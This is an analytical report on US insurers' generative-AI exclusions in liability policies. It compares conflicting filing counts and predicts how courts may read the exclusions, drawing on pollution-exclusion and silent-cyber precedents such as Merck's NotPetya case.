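Three organizations have counted the AI exclusions that insurers filed with the states. Their figures differ widely, but each organization counted something different over a different period, and none counted policies. The Information reported that states had approved more than 80% of requests, a figure that probably came from Wolfe Research. Insuraviews put the approval rate at just over 41%. Trades Coverage found that 58% of the records it located were in force.

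| | Wolfe Research | Insuraviews | Trades Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the figures appeared | The Information | A webinar, summarized by the Big “I” | A report, summarized by Rosanes |
| Period | Probably fall 2025 to April 2026 | January 1 to April 21, 2026 | Mid-2025 to July 31, 2026 |
| Unit | An insurer's request to a state | A form filed with a state | An exclusion record in one state |
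| Result | Over 80% approved | Over 41% approved, under 1% disapproved | 4,078 records, of which 2,369 (58%) were in force |
| What the organization sells | Research for investors | Filing data for insurers | Insurance for contractors |

All three businesses benefit when people pay attention to filings. Trades Coverage has the most direct interest, because a contractor who worries about a gap in coverage may shop for a new policy. Its total is also large because it counts each form once per jurisdiction. An insurer that files one form in 49 states and the District of Columbia creates 50 records. At that rate, 82 insurers filing one form each, or 27 filing three each, could account for the whole total. CSIS counts companies instead and reports that more than 60 property and casualty insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026.

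### How 80%, 41% and 58% can all be true

Insuraviews' approval rate looks low because it includes filings that states had not decided. Of every 100 AI exclusions filed, states had approved about 41 and disapproved at most one. The other 58 were still pending or had ended without a decision, for example because the insurer withdrew them. States had therefore approved about 98% of the filings they decided (about 41 of 42).

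Wolfe Research's 80% figure probably also includes undecided requests. If it covered only decided ones, states would have refused up to a fifth of them, which is hard to reconcile with Insuraviews' disapproval rate of less than 1%. The Korean newsletter that names Wolfe Research, valley.town's *인포스 위클리*, also describes the 80% as approvals "so far", which suggests that some requests were still pending.

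The remaining difference could come from the age of the filings. Berkshire Hathaway and Travelers began filing in the fall of 2025, so states had months to act on their early requests. Insuraviews counted only forms filed from January 1, including some filed a few days before its period ended.

Suppose insurers make 700 filings in the fall and another 300 at a steady pace from January 1 to April 21, and every state approves each filing after 65 days. By April 21, states have approved all 700 fall filings and 124 of the later ones. An analyst who starts counting in the fall finds an approval rate of 82%, while one who starts in January finds 41%, even though no state has refused a filing.

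Trades Coverage measured whether an exclusion was in force, which differs slightly from whether a state had approved it. A form that a state approves in June for use from October is not in force until October. In a file-and-use state, an insurer may be able to use a form that the state has not approved. It is a coincidence that 58% of Trades Coverage's records were in force and 58% of Insuraviews' filings had no decision.

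The Trades Coverage figure is lower than expected from the other two. If insurers had filed steadily from August 2025 and states had taken 65 days, about 82% of the records would have been in force by July 31, but 1,709 were not. At Insuraviews' disapproval rate, refusals would explain only about 40 of those. Insurers may have withdrawn many of the others or chosen later effective dates, or states may have taken longer than 65 days.

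The underlying lists of filings are needed to determine how much the three counts overlap, whether Wolfe Research treated Florida's informational filings as approvals, and whether a group that filed for ten subsidiaries was counted once or ten times. The comparison is feasible because, according to Milliman, most filing databases record the insurer, the line of business and the dates of submission and approval.

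### Who filed, when and for which policies

The Big “I” reported that seven insurers made more than 60% of the AI exclusion filings that Insuraviews analyzed, with Liberty Mutual and AXA together making almost 28%. AXA is missing from the article's separate list of top filers, which may be incomplete or may rank insurers by all their filings, not just those for AI exclusions.

Insuraviews' presenters thought this concentration suggested "coordinated form development and ISO influence". ISO's influence is enough to explain similar wording, because insurers can adopt the same standard form without coordinating. Large groups also tend to make more filings in general, since they sell many kinds of insurance through subsidiaries in most states.

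About 40% of the AI exclusions were for umbrella and excess policies, but so were about 40% of the exclusions of all kinds that the article lists (5,498 of 13,858), so insurers' attention to those policies is not specific to AI. The presenters thought the AI share showed that insurers were protecting their highest layers of coverage first, and they expected insurers of primary policies to follow.

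The article's count of 2,389 exclusions for CGL policies includes some unrelated to AI, such as those for war, human trafficking and PFAS chemicals. Trades Coverage found a coincidentally similar number of records in force, 2,369, but those concern generative AI and cover several kinds of policy.

Trades Coverage found no generative AI exclusions on file in mid-2025. Rosanes reported that filings began in August 2025 and peaked at 413 in February 2026. The peak may partly reflect the insurance calendar. Insuraviews found that insurers filed about 13,000 of the year's first 40,000 forms of all kinds in January, and its presenters said companies file early to prepare for major renewal dates. An insurer can attach an approved form to more policies every month without filing it again, so filings could fall after February even if insurers were still interested in the exclusions.

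Accounts also differ on how many states are involved. LaPorte, the marketing chief of the security software company Morphisec, wrote on July 1 that insurers had won approval "in all 50 states" but cited no source. Trades Coverage found at least one exclusion record in every state except Minnesota. It ran its search 30 days after LaPorte's article, so newer filings can't explain the difference. Trades Coverage's figure is the better one to use because it comes from a search of SERFF and Florida's I-File.

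### Why an approved exclusion may not be on any policy

Insurers often file forms they may never use. The Big "I" calls such a form a "back-pocket tool" and says companies file exclusions in batches to keep their options open. They may then apply an exclusion only to high-risk customers. An insurer with approval in 40 states might add its AI exclusion to the policy of a company that sells a medical chatbot but not to the policies of thousands of florists and plumbers. The filing data would be the same if the insurer added the exclusion to every policy.

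In November 2025, AIG told the Financial Times that it had filed generative AI exclusions but "has no plans to implement them at this time", according to PYMNTS. AIG's filings could therefore have added to counts of requests, and later of approvals, without changing any customer's coverage. The statement is now a year old, and AIG's policy software lists ISO's AI exclusions as options, so its plans may have changed.

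A count could include filings by insurers that don't want the exclusions. Many insurers authorize ISO to file forms on their behalf, and an ISO revision then usually applies to them from its effective date unless they choose otherwise. An insurer that wants to delay or decline the revision may have to notify the state in its own filing. That filing might list CG 40 47 by number, so someone searching for the form could count it as a request to exclude AI.

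Filing counts can also understate how many insurers have access to the exclusion. A single ISO filing can make it available to many insurers in a state, and they may not have to file the form again before attaching it to policies.

Trades Coverage's figures leave out surplus lines policies, so Rosanes concluded that exclusions are probably more widespread than the figures suggest. The omission could matter because surplus lines insurers may cover some of the businesses that depend most on AI. The counts also leave out forms that admitted insurers don't have to file, such as those for Maryland's larger commercial policyholders.

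Filing counts can overstate the loss of coverage in the admitted market and understate it elsewhere. Assuming that a fixed share of filings leads to exclusions on policies does not correct for this, because that share may be zero for one insurer and close to 100% for another.

### The missing count of policies

No insurer, regulator or research firm appears to have published the number of policies that carry an AI exclusion. Insurers know which forms they attach to their policies, so a state could collect the figures through a data call, a formal request that insurers report specified information. The most useful figures would be the share of CGL policies with each form and the share of premium those policies represent, since an exclusion on one hospital chain's policy can remove more coverage than exclusions on a hundred bookshops' policies.

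People who work with the forms have given only rough impressions of how many insurers use them. In early April 2026, John Farley of the broker Gallagher told Lerner that "a few carriers" were starting to adopt ISO's exclusions and that the market was "just at the very beginning". By July, Joe Lam of Verisk still didn't know how many insurers were adopting them. The lawyer Alana McMullin told Insurance Journal (2026) that adoption would probably follow the rise in filings, but that it might not be clear how widely the exclusions were used until renewals came in.

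In its paper, CSIS also warns that AI exclusions could become the norm in the next round of renewals, and it assumes that most companies' liability policies still cover AI.

A business keeps its coverage until its own insurer attaches the exclusion form to its policy. The 80% approval rate therefore doesn't show that the gap in coverage already exists, although valley.town says it does in its advice to insurance professionals.

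Rosanes (2026) makes a similar unsupported inference in the headline of a September trade article, *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies*. The article supports its claim that "adoption moved quickly" with a list of insurers that had filed exclusions, including AIG, and with the 2,369 records in force. Those are records of forms that insurers may use, and some are for umbrella or other policies. The headline could be true, because one large insurer could attach CG 40 47 to thousands of policies in a month, but the filing records don't establish that any insurer has done so.

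LaPorte cites unnamed "industry estimates" that a large majority of new commercial forms use ISO's AI exclusion language. The closest published figure, an 82% estimate that PYMNTS attributed to PHL Firm, covers ISO forms of every kind.

The most recent claim comes from Erin Kenneally, whose company DLTASKOP aims to provide evidence that underwriters can use to price AI risk. She said in November that insurers are writing AI out of policies faster than they are writing it in (Hinton, 2026, *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover*). She may be right, but this could be true even if insurers had changed few policies. If they had added AI exclusions to 2% of policies and express AI coverage to 1%, exclusions would be spreading twice as fast, but 98% of policies would still have no AI exclusion.

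## How courts may read the exclusions

As of early December 2026, no court appears to have ruled on an AI exclusion, and no lawsuit over one is widely known. In July, insurance lawyer Alana McMullin told Carrier Management there was no bellwether case yet. McMullin thought the first disputes might concern D&O and E&O policies, since many AI lawsuits are about what companies told their shareholders. Predictions about the ISO forms therefore have to be based on how courts have treated older exclusions.

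In February 2026, a Delaware judge held that Meta's liability insurers, including units of Hartford and Chubb, did not have to defend it against lawsuits alleging that its platforms addicted children, according to Bloomberg Government's *Meta Loses Bid for Insurance in Social Media Addiction Cases* (2026). This is the closest recent ruling, though it did not involve an AI exclusion. The judge found no "occurrence" because the lawsuits alleged only intentional conduct. *Insurance Coverage for Emerging AI and Social Media Liabilities*, by the law firm Barnes & Thornburg, explains that the court did not regard the harm as an accident because Meta had intended its design choices. An insurer could make the same argument about a chatbot designed to keep users talking, and might win without an AI exclusion. The argument is much weaker against a builder who relied on a bad AI drawing, because the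 builder didn't intend anything harmful.

### The rules a court would start from

State law governs most insurance disputes, but the basic rules are similar across the country. The Illinois Supreme Court set them out in *American States Insurance Co. v. Koloms* (1997), a case about fumes from a faulty furnace. A court gives clear words their ordinary meaning. If the words have more than one reasonable meaning, the court adopts the one that favors the policyholder, because the insurer wrote the policy. Courts also read exclusions more narrowly than the terms that grant coverage.

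In Bernhardt v. Hartford (1994), which the Illinois judges discussed, a Maryland appeals court said a policy can be ambiguous in two ways. Its words can be unclear in themselves, or they can become unclear when applied to particular facts. The word "responses" in ISO's definition of generative AI may be unclear in itself. "Arising out of" could become ambiguous when an employee checks and approves what an AI tool wrote.

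A policyholder's reading of an exclusion has to be reasonable, but it doesn't have to be the best one. In July 2025 the US Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit set aside a ruling that an intellectual property exclusion unambiguously barred coverage, because the policyholder's reading was reasonable, according to Law360's *Mealey's Emerging Insurance Disputes*.

A broad term is not necessarily ambiguous. In *Griffith Foods International, Inc. v. National Union Fire Insurance Company of Pittsburgh* (2026), the Illinois Supreme Court repeated the rule that judges "will not strain to find an ambiguity where none exists". This rule weakens the argument in National Law Review that Berkley's definition of AI is open to "a myriad of interpretations" and that perhaps only an AI engineer could understand it. A judge could agree that the definition is hard to apply to a sales forecasting tool and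 still find that it plainly includes a chatbot.

The policyholder must first show that a claim falls within the policy's basic coverage. The insurer must then prove that an exclusion applies. That may be difficult if nobody recorded which parts of a plan came from an AI tool. The insurer would need saved prompts, files or testimony, though CGL policies require the policyholder to cooperate with the insurer's investigation.

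An insurer's duty to defend is broader than its duty to pay damages. A court usually compares the complaint with the policy, and if any claim could be covered, the insurer generally has to defend the entire lawsuit, as Policyholder Pulse points out.

The injured person's lawyer can influence this comparison. A complaint about a collapsed building can allege careless construction without mentioning AI, and the lawyer has good reason to leave AI out, because the insurer may be the only party able to pay. In states where courts look only at the complaint and the policy, the insurer would then have to defend the policyholder. It would probably do so under a "reservation of rights", which lets it deny coverage later if the facts support the exclusion. The AI exclusion may therefore save insurers less on legal fees than on damages.

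### How close the connection to AI must be

Courts in most states read "arising out of" as requiring a looser connection than "caused by". Florida's Supreme Court did so in Taurus Holdings v. USF&G (2005), in which cities had sued a gun maker over the costs of gun violence. The maker's policies excluded injuries arising out of its products. The court applied the exclusion even though other people had fired the guns, because the phrase requires some causal connection, beyond mere coincidence, but not a direct cause.

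Policyholders worry that courts will read the exclusions broadly. Shumaker warns that AI does not have to be the only cause of a loss, so the parties may dispute whether it was "connected closely enough" to the harm. Policyholder Pulse says, however, that courts have refused to apply such wording to claims only remotely connected to the excluded conduct.

These positions lead to two tests. Under a broad test, the exclusion applies if the injury would not have happened but for the generative AI. Under a narrow test, the AI must also have been a direct and substantial cause. Some courts apply the narrow test only to exclusions, so they can read the same phrase more broadly in a policy's coverage grant than in its exclusions.

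### One AI estimate and a collapsed walkway

Matt Levin raised with Rosanes the case of a job with a single AI-assisted estimate. Whether CG 40 47 would apply to that job depends on the test the court uses and on details that might not emerge until trial.

Suppose a contractor is building a covered walkway outside a clinic. The engineer's drawings call for 60 steel brackets. An estimator uploads the drawings to a generative AI tool, which produces a materials list with only 40. The purchasing manager orders 40, and the foreman spaces them farther apart than the drawings show. A year later the walkway falls on a patient, who sues the contractor for $600,000. The contractor's CGL policy includes CG 40 47.

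The contractor can easily show that Coverage A would ordinarily apply, because the patient suffered a bodily injury in an accident. The insurer then has to prove that the tool meets ISO's definition and that it produced the list. It can prove both, because a written list of materials is content and the estimator saved the file. The remaining dispute is about causation.

Under the broad test, the insurer has a simple case. The crew used 40 brackets because the AI tool listed 40, and the walkway would have stood with 60. The estimate was a small part of the job, but the exclusion sets no minimum for the AI's contribution. The mistake also still came from the tool, even though three employees could have caught it.

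The contractor needs evidence that breaks this causal chain, such as an engineer's report showing that the walkway would have fallen even with 60 brackets, or proof that the foreman ignored the list and chose 40 to save time. Arguing that a human estimator could have made the same mistake would not help much, because the test concerns what actually happened. On the basic facts alone, the insurer would probably win.

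Under the narrow test, the contractor can argue that the foreman caused the collapse. The foreman had the correct drawings and was responsible for following them, and the AI tool only produced a shopping list. Careless building that injures a visitor is the kind of risk for which contractors buy CGL policies. ISO could have excluded injuries to which AI contributed "in whole or in part", and a court should not add those words.

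The insurer would answer that a materials list with too few parts naturally leads to a structure with too few parts, and that the foreman passed on the AI tool's error without adding a new one. This argument is convincing if the crew simply installed what arrived. It is less convincing if the foreman noticed the shortage, understood the danger and went ahead, because the contractor could then point to a separate human decision.

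The table shows how changes in the facts might affect the outcome.

| What happened | Broad test | Narrow test |
|---|---|---|
| The AI tool only priced the job, and the crew misread the drawings | Covered | Covered |
| The AI list was short, and the crew installed what arrived | Excluded | Probably excluded |
| The AI list was short, and the foreman noticed but went ahead | Probably excluded | Probably covered |
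| The AI list was short, but weak concrete would have caused the collapse anyway | Probably covered | Probably covered |

Different wording could change these answers. An insurer might contest even the first case under an exclusion like Hamilton's, which applies to claims "in any way involving" generative AI.

#### When a loss has several causes

The weak concrete raises a separate legal problem, because states disagree about what happens when a covered cause and an excluded cause combine. California's Supreme Court considered this in State Farm v. Partridge (1973). A man had filed down the trigger of his pistol so that it would fire more easily, and went hunting in his truck. The truck hit a bump, and the pistol fired and wounded a passenger. His homeowner's policy excluded injuries arising out of the use of a vehicle, but the court held that the policy covered this injury because filing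 the trigger was a separate act of negligence.

A contractor in California could compare the weak concrete to the filed gun trigger, since pouring bad concrete is careless whether or not anyone uses AI. The comparison is harder to make for the brackets, because the foreman spaced them in response to the short list. Courts elsewhere may look for the predominant cause, an approach more common in property insurance, or deny coverage if an excluded cause contributed at all.

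Insurers can use more explicit wording to settle in advance whether an exclusion applies to losses with mixed causes. Troutman Pepper Locke's *Illinois Court Finds No Coverage for Village Based on Policies’ Absolute Pollution* describes exclusions for injuries that would not have occurred "in whole or part but for" the release of pollutants. CG 40 47 has no such wording. A policyholder can argue that insurers know how to exclude losses with mixed causes and that ISO chose not to.

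### What courts did with the pollution exclusion

The pollution exclusion is the best available guide to how courts might treat the AI exclusion. Like the AI exclusion, it applies to injuries "arising out of" something insurers define broadly, and insurers added it to CGL policies when they feared a wave of new claims. Courts have interpreted it for about fifty years and still disagree about its scope. According to PropertyCasualty360's *Absolute Pollution Exclusion* (2008), some courts limit it to traditional environmental pollution, while others also apply it to negligence involving hazardous substances.

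The Koloms case began in September 1990, when a furnace in a commercial building in Illinois leaked carbon monoxide. Several office workers became ill, and six sued the building's owners. The owners' CGL policy excluded injuries arising out of the release of "pollutants", which it defined as any irritant or contaminant, including fumes. The insurer argued that carbon monoxide is a toxic gas that federal law regulates as a pollutant.

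The Illinois Supreme Court accepted that the wording was specific, but found that a literal reading made the exclusion far too broad. It cited a federal court's example of a person who slips on spilled drain cleaner, which is an irritant, although the fall would not ordinarily be called pollution. The court found that insurers had written the exclusion mainly to avoid the enormous cost of environmental lawsuits. It therefore limited the exclusion to traditional environmental pollution, and the insurer had to defend the owners. Justice Heiple dissented, calling the decision "contract reconstruction" and arguing that it left words with no meaning.

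The Maryland appeals court in Bernhardt had reached the opposite result on similar facts. A blocked chimney flue had filled an apartment building with carbon monoxide, and the owner argued that the exclusion was meant for industrial polluters. The judges rejected this argument, noting that the words "industry" and "industrial" appeared nowhere in the exclusion and that insurers had deliberately attached it to the policies of non-industrial businesses. A year later, Maryland's highest court sided with the narrower reading in Sullins v. Allstate. But in 1998, Florida's Supreme Court applied the exclusion as written to ammonia spilled from a blueprint machine.

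#### How far the comparison helps policyholders

A policyholder with an AI exclusion could use the reasoning in Koloms to argue that the exclusion applies only to new kinds of harm. Verisk told Independent Agent that the forms let insurers "generally exclude this emerging exposure", and its vice president Joe Lam told Carrier Management that the technology would create exposures "never contemplated before". A chatbot that encourages a user's delusions might be such an exposure, but a walkway built with too few brackets is not, because contractors made that kind of mistake long before generative AI existed.

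The insurer has a good reply, because CG 40 47 lacks the kind of wording that the Illinois judges used to narrow the pollution exclusion. "Pollution" has an ordinary meaning that is narrower than the exclusion's definition, and the judges also relied on "discharge", "dispersal", "release" and "escape", which they considered environmental terms. CG 40 47 identifies a technology, and there is no traditional category of generative AI injury to which a court could confine it. An insurer could also borrow from Bernhardt and argue that if ISO had been concerned only with chatbot companies, it would not have written a form that insurers can attach to a roofer's policy.

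If courts read the AI exclusion narrowly, they are therefore more likely to rely on the causal test than on the exclusion's purpose. A court that dislikes the result in the walkway case can hold that the injury arose out of the foreman's work without inventing a category.

Courts may decide similar claims differently even when they apply a settled rule. Two Illinois appeals courts each asked whether water contamination was traditional environmental pollution. In 2013, one applied pollution exclusions to a village that had supplied contaminated tap water, which left the village without coverage. In 2023, the other refused to apply an exclusion to water containing iron, lead and bacteria from decaying pipes, according to Simpson Thacher's *Illinois appellate court says that trial court erred in dismissing water contamination* (2023).

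The Illinois Supreme Court returned to the pollution exclusion in Griffith Foods, decided on January 23, 2026. Residents of Willowbrook, Illinois, alleged that a plant for sterilizing medical equipment had emitted ethylene oxide gas for more than 35 years and given some of them cancer. The plant's owners argued that the emissions were not pollution because the state had permitted them. The court held that the permit was irrelevant because the exclusion makes no exception for authorized emissions, and it overruled two earlier appeals court decisions to the extent that they conflicted.

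By the same logic, a hospital could not avoid an AI exclusion by showing that a federal agency had cleared its AI tool. The decision keeps the limit from Koloms, but it shows that judges who look beyond an exclusion's wording will still apply it to the losses that led insurers to write it.

### Whether insurers' statements to regulators could bind them

Under a doctrine called regulatory estoppel, courts may hold insurers to what they told state regulators when they sought approval for a form. Anderson Kill (2004), a law firm that represents policyholders, says the doctrine applies to filings in which insurers explained what a standard form was meant to cover.

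The leading case is the New Jersey Supreme Court's *Morton Intern. v. General Acc. Ins* (1993). A mercury processing plant had polluted Berry's Creek for decades, and the dispute concerned an earlier version of the pollution exclusion, which made an exception for "sudden and accidental" releases. Insurance industry groups had submitted that version to the states in 1970. They told regulators that it merely clarified existing coverage, and told Georgia's regulator that it would mean "no change" for "the vast majority of risks". In court, insurers argued that the same words removed coverage for all gradual pollution.

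The New Jersey court agreed with the insurers about the exclusion's literal meaning but refused to enforce it. Only regulators had been able to bargain with the industry, because businesses had little choice but to buy the standard policy. The court reasoned that the state would have required a significant cut in premiums if insurers had admitted how much coverage they were removing. It therefore applied the exclusion only to policyholders who had intentionally released a known pollutant.

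West Virginia's highest court reached a similar result, relying partly on an affidavit from the former insurance commissioner. The commissioner had approved the exclusion only "to the extent that said exclusions are mere clarifications" of existing coverage. FindLaw's *Pennsylvania Supreme Court Issues Two Important Insurance Coverage Opinions* reports that Pennsylvania's Supreme Court voted 3–2 in 2001 to let policyholders pursue the argument. Most states have not adopted the doctrine.

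Insurers seem to have been more candid about AI. Verisk has said publicly that its forms exclude generative AI exposures, each form has "Exclusion" in its title, and Connecticut requires insurers to disclose in the filing when a change restricts coverage. If ISO said the same in its filing memoranda, a policyholder can't claim that regulators mistook the forms for a clarification. AIG called generative AI a "wide-ranging technology" in its Illinois filing, which would probably help the insurer because it suggests a broad exclusion.

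Policyholders have a better argument based on premiums. Lam argues that insurers never charged for AI risk, and an insurer may have given a state that reason for saying its exclusion would not affect rates. But premiums did include the cost of contractors' miscounted brackets. If the insurer later uses the exclusion to deny a claim over a miscount, the contractor could argue that the state approved the form on the understanding that it removed only new risks. This argument depends on what the insurer wrote in its filing, which lawyers can usually check because most filings are public.

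The argument would be weaker in Florida, where an insurer can certify a commercial form and file it for information only. No official has to be persuaded to accept the form, so it would be hard to show that a misleading statement led to approval. ISO's AI exclusions are also optional, whereas businesses could hardly avoid the clause in the New Jersey case.

Policyholder Pulse notes that courts sometimes treat a new exclusion as evidence that earlier policies were broader. If an insurer told a state in 2025 that its AI exclusion reduces coverage, a business with a claim under its 2023 policy can cite the filing as evidence that the older policy covered AI. An insurer that instead called the exclusion a clarification would be making the same claim the industry made about its pollution exclusion in 1970.

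### When an exclusion makes coverage illusory

Policyholders may also argue that an exclusion is so broad that it makes their coverage illusory, because the insurance they paid for could hardly ever apply. Courts can respond by reading the exclusion more narrowly or refusing to enforce it. Policyholder Pulse predicts that this argument will become stronger as businesses use AI in more of their work.

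For most businesses, the argument that the exclusion makes coverage illusory would fail today. Every exclusion removes some valuable coverage, but a policy is not usually illusory if it still covers a realistic range of losses. A roofer whose policy includes CG 40 47, for example, is still insured if a worker drops a hammer on a passerby.

The argument is more likely to succeed when the exclusion removes the main risk of the business that bought the policy. In American States v. Kiger (1996), an insurer had sold a gas station a liability policy and then argued that gasoline leaked from the station was an excluded pollutant. Indiana's Supreme Court refused to read the exclusion literally because doing so would "negate virtually all coverage".

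A company that sells a chatbot could make the same complaint about CG 40 47, since its insurer knew what the business did. But its CGL policy would still cover a visitor who trips in the lobby, and some courts would consider that enough coverage. The company would have a stronger case if it had bought a separate products policy, which would not cover that accident. If a publisher sold only AI-written repair manuals and its products policy included CG 35 08, almost every injury claim over the manuals would arise out of their text and be excluded, so the publisher would have paid a premium for almost no coverage.

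A court might also ask whether the business could have bought the missing coverage elsewhere. The Illinois judges in Griffith Foods noted that insurers sell separate pollution policies, so businesses can still insure against pollution when a CGL policy excludes it. An AI company that turned down a separate AI policy would have trouble claiming its insurer had misled it. A small contractor could reply that Trades Coverage found no admitted insurer selling such a policy, but the contractor's CGL policy would still cover most of its ordinary accidents.

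## Silent cyber losses as a precedent

Insurers and policyholders both point to cyber insurance when they predict where AI exclusions will lead. Lyons recalls that insurers responded to hacking losses they had not planned to cover with cyber exclusions and "a booming market in dedicated cyber products". Fenwick accepts the comparison but expects the change to be faster and more fragmented with AI. That history runs from the 2011 hack of a game network to a US cyber insurance market worth about $9 billion a year, and some parts of it apply to AI much better than others.

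### Data breaches under CGL policies

In April 2011 hackers broke into Sony's PlayStation Network and stole the personal information of 77 million users. Customers filed more than 50 class actions, and estimates of Sony's losses reached $2 billion, according to the law firm Dorsey (2014). Sony asked Zurich, one of its CGL insurers, to defend it. Zurich refused and took the dispute to court that July.

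The case concerned Coverage B, which insured the "publication" of material that violates a person's right of privacy. On February 21, 2014, a New York trial judge held that the hackers' acts were not a publication of that kind and ruled for Zurich. Sony appealed, but the companies settled in April 2015 before the appeals court ruled, Insurance Journal reported. Linda Kornfeld, a lawyer not involved in the case, said the ruling should remain an outlier.

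A second case, however, went against the insurer. Portal Healthcare Solutions stored medical records for a hospital, and two patients who searched for their own names on Google found their records as the first result. Travelers, Portal's insurer, argued that a company hired to keep records private could not have published them. In *Travelers Indemnity Company of America v. Portal Healthcare Solutions, LLC* (2014), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia disagreed because any member of the public could retrieve the records, so Travelers had to defend Portal.

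A federal appeals court affirmed that decision in an unpublished opinion on April 11, 2016, according to the law firm Locke Lord (2016). The ruling did not settle the question nationally. Halloran Sage's *Fourth Circuit Affirms Duty to Defend Cyber Claim Under CGL Policy* (2016) noted that it conflicted with at least two state court decisions, including one from the Connecticut Supreme Court.

In both cases the parties disputed whether the policy's basic coverage applied. Many AI claims, such as the injured patient's in the walkway example, would easily fall within that coverage.

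### ISO's data breach exclusions of 2014

ISO introduced three data breach exclusions on May 1, 2014, without waiting for the appeals. The set looks much like the AI forms of 2026. CG 21 06 and CG 21 07 apply to Coverage A and Coverage B, while CG 21 08 applies only to Coverage B.

ISO's Ron Beiderman said in Insurance Journal's *ISO Comments on CGL Endorsements for Data Breach Liability Exclusions* (2014) that the forms were available in 53 of 54 US jurisdictions by mid-June. The exception was Maryland, which is now among the three states with the most approvals of AI exclusions. Beiderman could not say how insurers were using the forms, "if at all", and Joe Lam gave much the same answer about the AI exclusions 12 years later. The data breach forms are therefore a precedent for wide approval of an ISO exclusion with no record of how many policies carry it.

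The 2014 forms removed less coverage than CG 40 47 does. The standard CGL policy already excluded damages from lost or corrupted electronic data, as United Policyholders explained, and courts disagreed about whether Coverage B applied to breaches. ISO could plausibly say that insurers had never planned to cover breaches. CG 40 47 also excludes ordinary injuries and property damage that a CGL policy would otherwise cover with little dispute.

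CG 21 06 also has an exception for some bodily injuries, which CG 40 47 lacks. If a caterer's allergy records become corrupted and an allergic guest eats peanuts, a policy with CG 21 06 could still cover the caterer for the guest's injury. If the guest ate them because a chatbot wrote the menu and failed to list the peanuts, CG 40 47 would probably remove coverage for the same injury.

ISO also acted earlier on AI than it had on data breaches. Beiderman said ISO tried not to respond "too quickly" to a new issue, because it could tailor its forms better once the issue had developed. ISO released the data exclusions three years after the Sony breach and the resulting class actions. It released the AI exclusions before CGL insurers had faced any comparable wave of claims, so it had less experience to draw on when deciding what to leave covered.

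### NotPetya and the property insurers

The largest silent cyber losses came from property insurance. Attackers broke into the systems of the Ukrainian company that made M.E.Doc, a program businesses used to send tax data to the Ukrainian government, and hid a backdoor in the program's routine updates. On June 27, 2017, they used the backdoor to release NotPetya, malware that encrypted victims' files and displayed a ransom demand.

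Merck, the American drug company, had a server in Ukraine that downloaded M.E.Doc updates automatically. NotPetya infected about 10,000 Merck machines within 90 seconds and more than 40,000 in all. It reached at least 64 countries. The Superior Court of New Jersey, Appellate Division, gave these details in *Merck & Co., Inc. v. Ace American Insurance Company* (2023).

PCS, a Verisk unit that estimates insurers' losses from catastrophes, put the economic damage from NotPetya at $10 billion and the insured loss at more than $3 billion. Verisk's *Could NotPetya's Tail Be Growing?*, published in July 2019, attributed about 85% of the insured loss to "non-affirmative" (silent) property coverage. Artemis' *Merck & silent cyber impacts drove Petya industry loss*, also drawing on PCS, put the insured loss at just under $3.3 billion and the silent share at around 90%. Merck accounted for roughly $2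 billion of the insured loss, including $250 million from a dedicated cyber policy.

The two best-known silent cyber claims were made under policies that mentioned cyber damage, although such losses are often described as falling on policies that never did. Merck's property policies expressly covered the "destruction, distortion or corruption of any computer data" and some losses when a malicious act stopped its computers from working. Covington (2023), the law firm that represented Merck, says the policies "expressly cover cyber losses". The food company Mondelez had a Zurich policy that named damage from "the malicious introduction of a machine code or instruction", according to PropertyCasualty360 (2019).

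PCS's label makes more sense as a description of the type of policy, since these were property policies and insurers may not have set aside any premium for a global malware attack. If the $1.75 billion that PCS treated as Merck's silent loss counts as express coverage instead, the silent share of the $3.3 billion falls from about 90% to about 37%.

The totals are also estimates, and insurers may have paid less. The $1.75 billion equals the combined limits of Merck's property policies, and most of its insurers denied the claim.

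### How the Merck and Mondelez cases ended

Merck's insurers relied on an exclusion for "hostile or warlike action" by a government or its agents. Their consultant had concluded that the attackers very likely worked for Russia. Merck sued in August 2018 over 26 policies. Many insurers settled, and eight were still contesting about $699 million of coverage by the time of the appeal.

On May 1, 2023, the Superior Court of New Jersey, Appellate Division, ruled for Merck. It held that the exclusion required military action, and that an attack on an accounting software company did not qualify, regardless of who had ordered it. The trial judge had said that insurers knew cyberattacks were becoming more common and "did nothing to change the language".

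New Jersey's Supreme Court agreed in July 2023 to hear the insurers' appeal, according to Insurance Journal's *Merck Settles Coverage Dispute With Insurers Over War Exclusion in NotPetya Attack* (2024). Bloomberg Law's *Merck $1.4 Billion Cyberhack Settlement Ends 'Warlike' Act Claim* (2024) reported that the parties settled on confidential terms on January 3, 2024, just before oral argument. The lower court's ruling stands without a decision from the state's highest court.

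Mondelez claimed $100 million for 1,700 servers, 24,000 laptops and other losses. Zurich first agreed to advance $10 million, then denied the claim on June 1, 2018, withdrew the denial in July and renewed it in October, according to a presentation by Masters (2022). The companies settled on October 27, 2022, the day a two-week trial was due to close (Wood, 2022, *Mondelez, Zurich Settle NotPetya Dispute Before Trial Close*). They did not disclose the terms (The Record, *Mondelez and Zurich reach settlement in NotPetya cyberattack insurance suit*).

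The Merck ruling helps explain why insurers want an exclusion that names generative AI. An insurer that tries to apply an old exclusion to a new risk may lose, and a court may hold its failure to update the wording against it. The ruling is also useful to a business whose policy still doesn't mention AI.

It is much less useful against CG 40 47, which names the technology. The New Jersey judges also cited an earlier case in which the state's Supreme Court enforced an exclusion for claims "in any way connected with" a company's work in certain New York counties. An insurer could cite that case to support Hamilton's similarly worded AI exclusion.

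### The Lloyd's requirement

British authorities pressed insurers to end silent coverage before either case was over. In January 2019 the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises UK insurers, told them to plan how to reduce unintended cyber exposure. Lloyd's of London followed on July 4 with a market bulletin, Dunn's *Providing clarity for Lloyd's customers on coverage for cyber exposures* (2019).

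The bulletin required every policy to either exclude cyber losses or expressly cover them. The rule took effect on January 1, 2020 for policies covering damage to the customer's own property. Lloyd's extended it to other kinds of insurance in three more phases, the last on July 1, 2021, according to a timeline from Marsh.

An underwriter could comply with the rule by covering cyber losses, so it didn't favor exclusions. A similar rule for AI would give businesses the clarity that insurers say exclusions provide, and let each insurer decide what to cover. No US state appears to have adopted one.

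Silent cyber persisted outside Lloyd's after the rule. In February 2021, New York's insurance regulator warned that the risk might exist in many types of policy. In October of that year, analysts estimated US property insurers' exposure at $12.5 billion, according to Claims Journal's *Property Insurers Exposed to $12.5B in 'Silent Cyber' Losses, Market Analysts Say* (2021).

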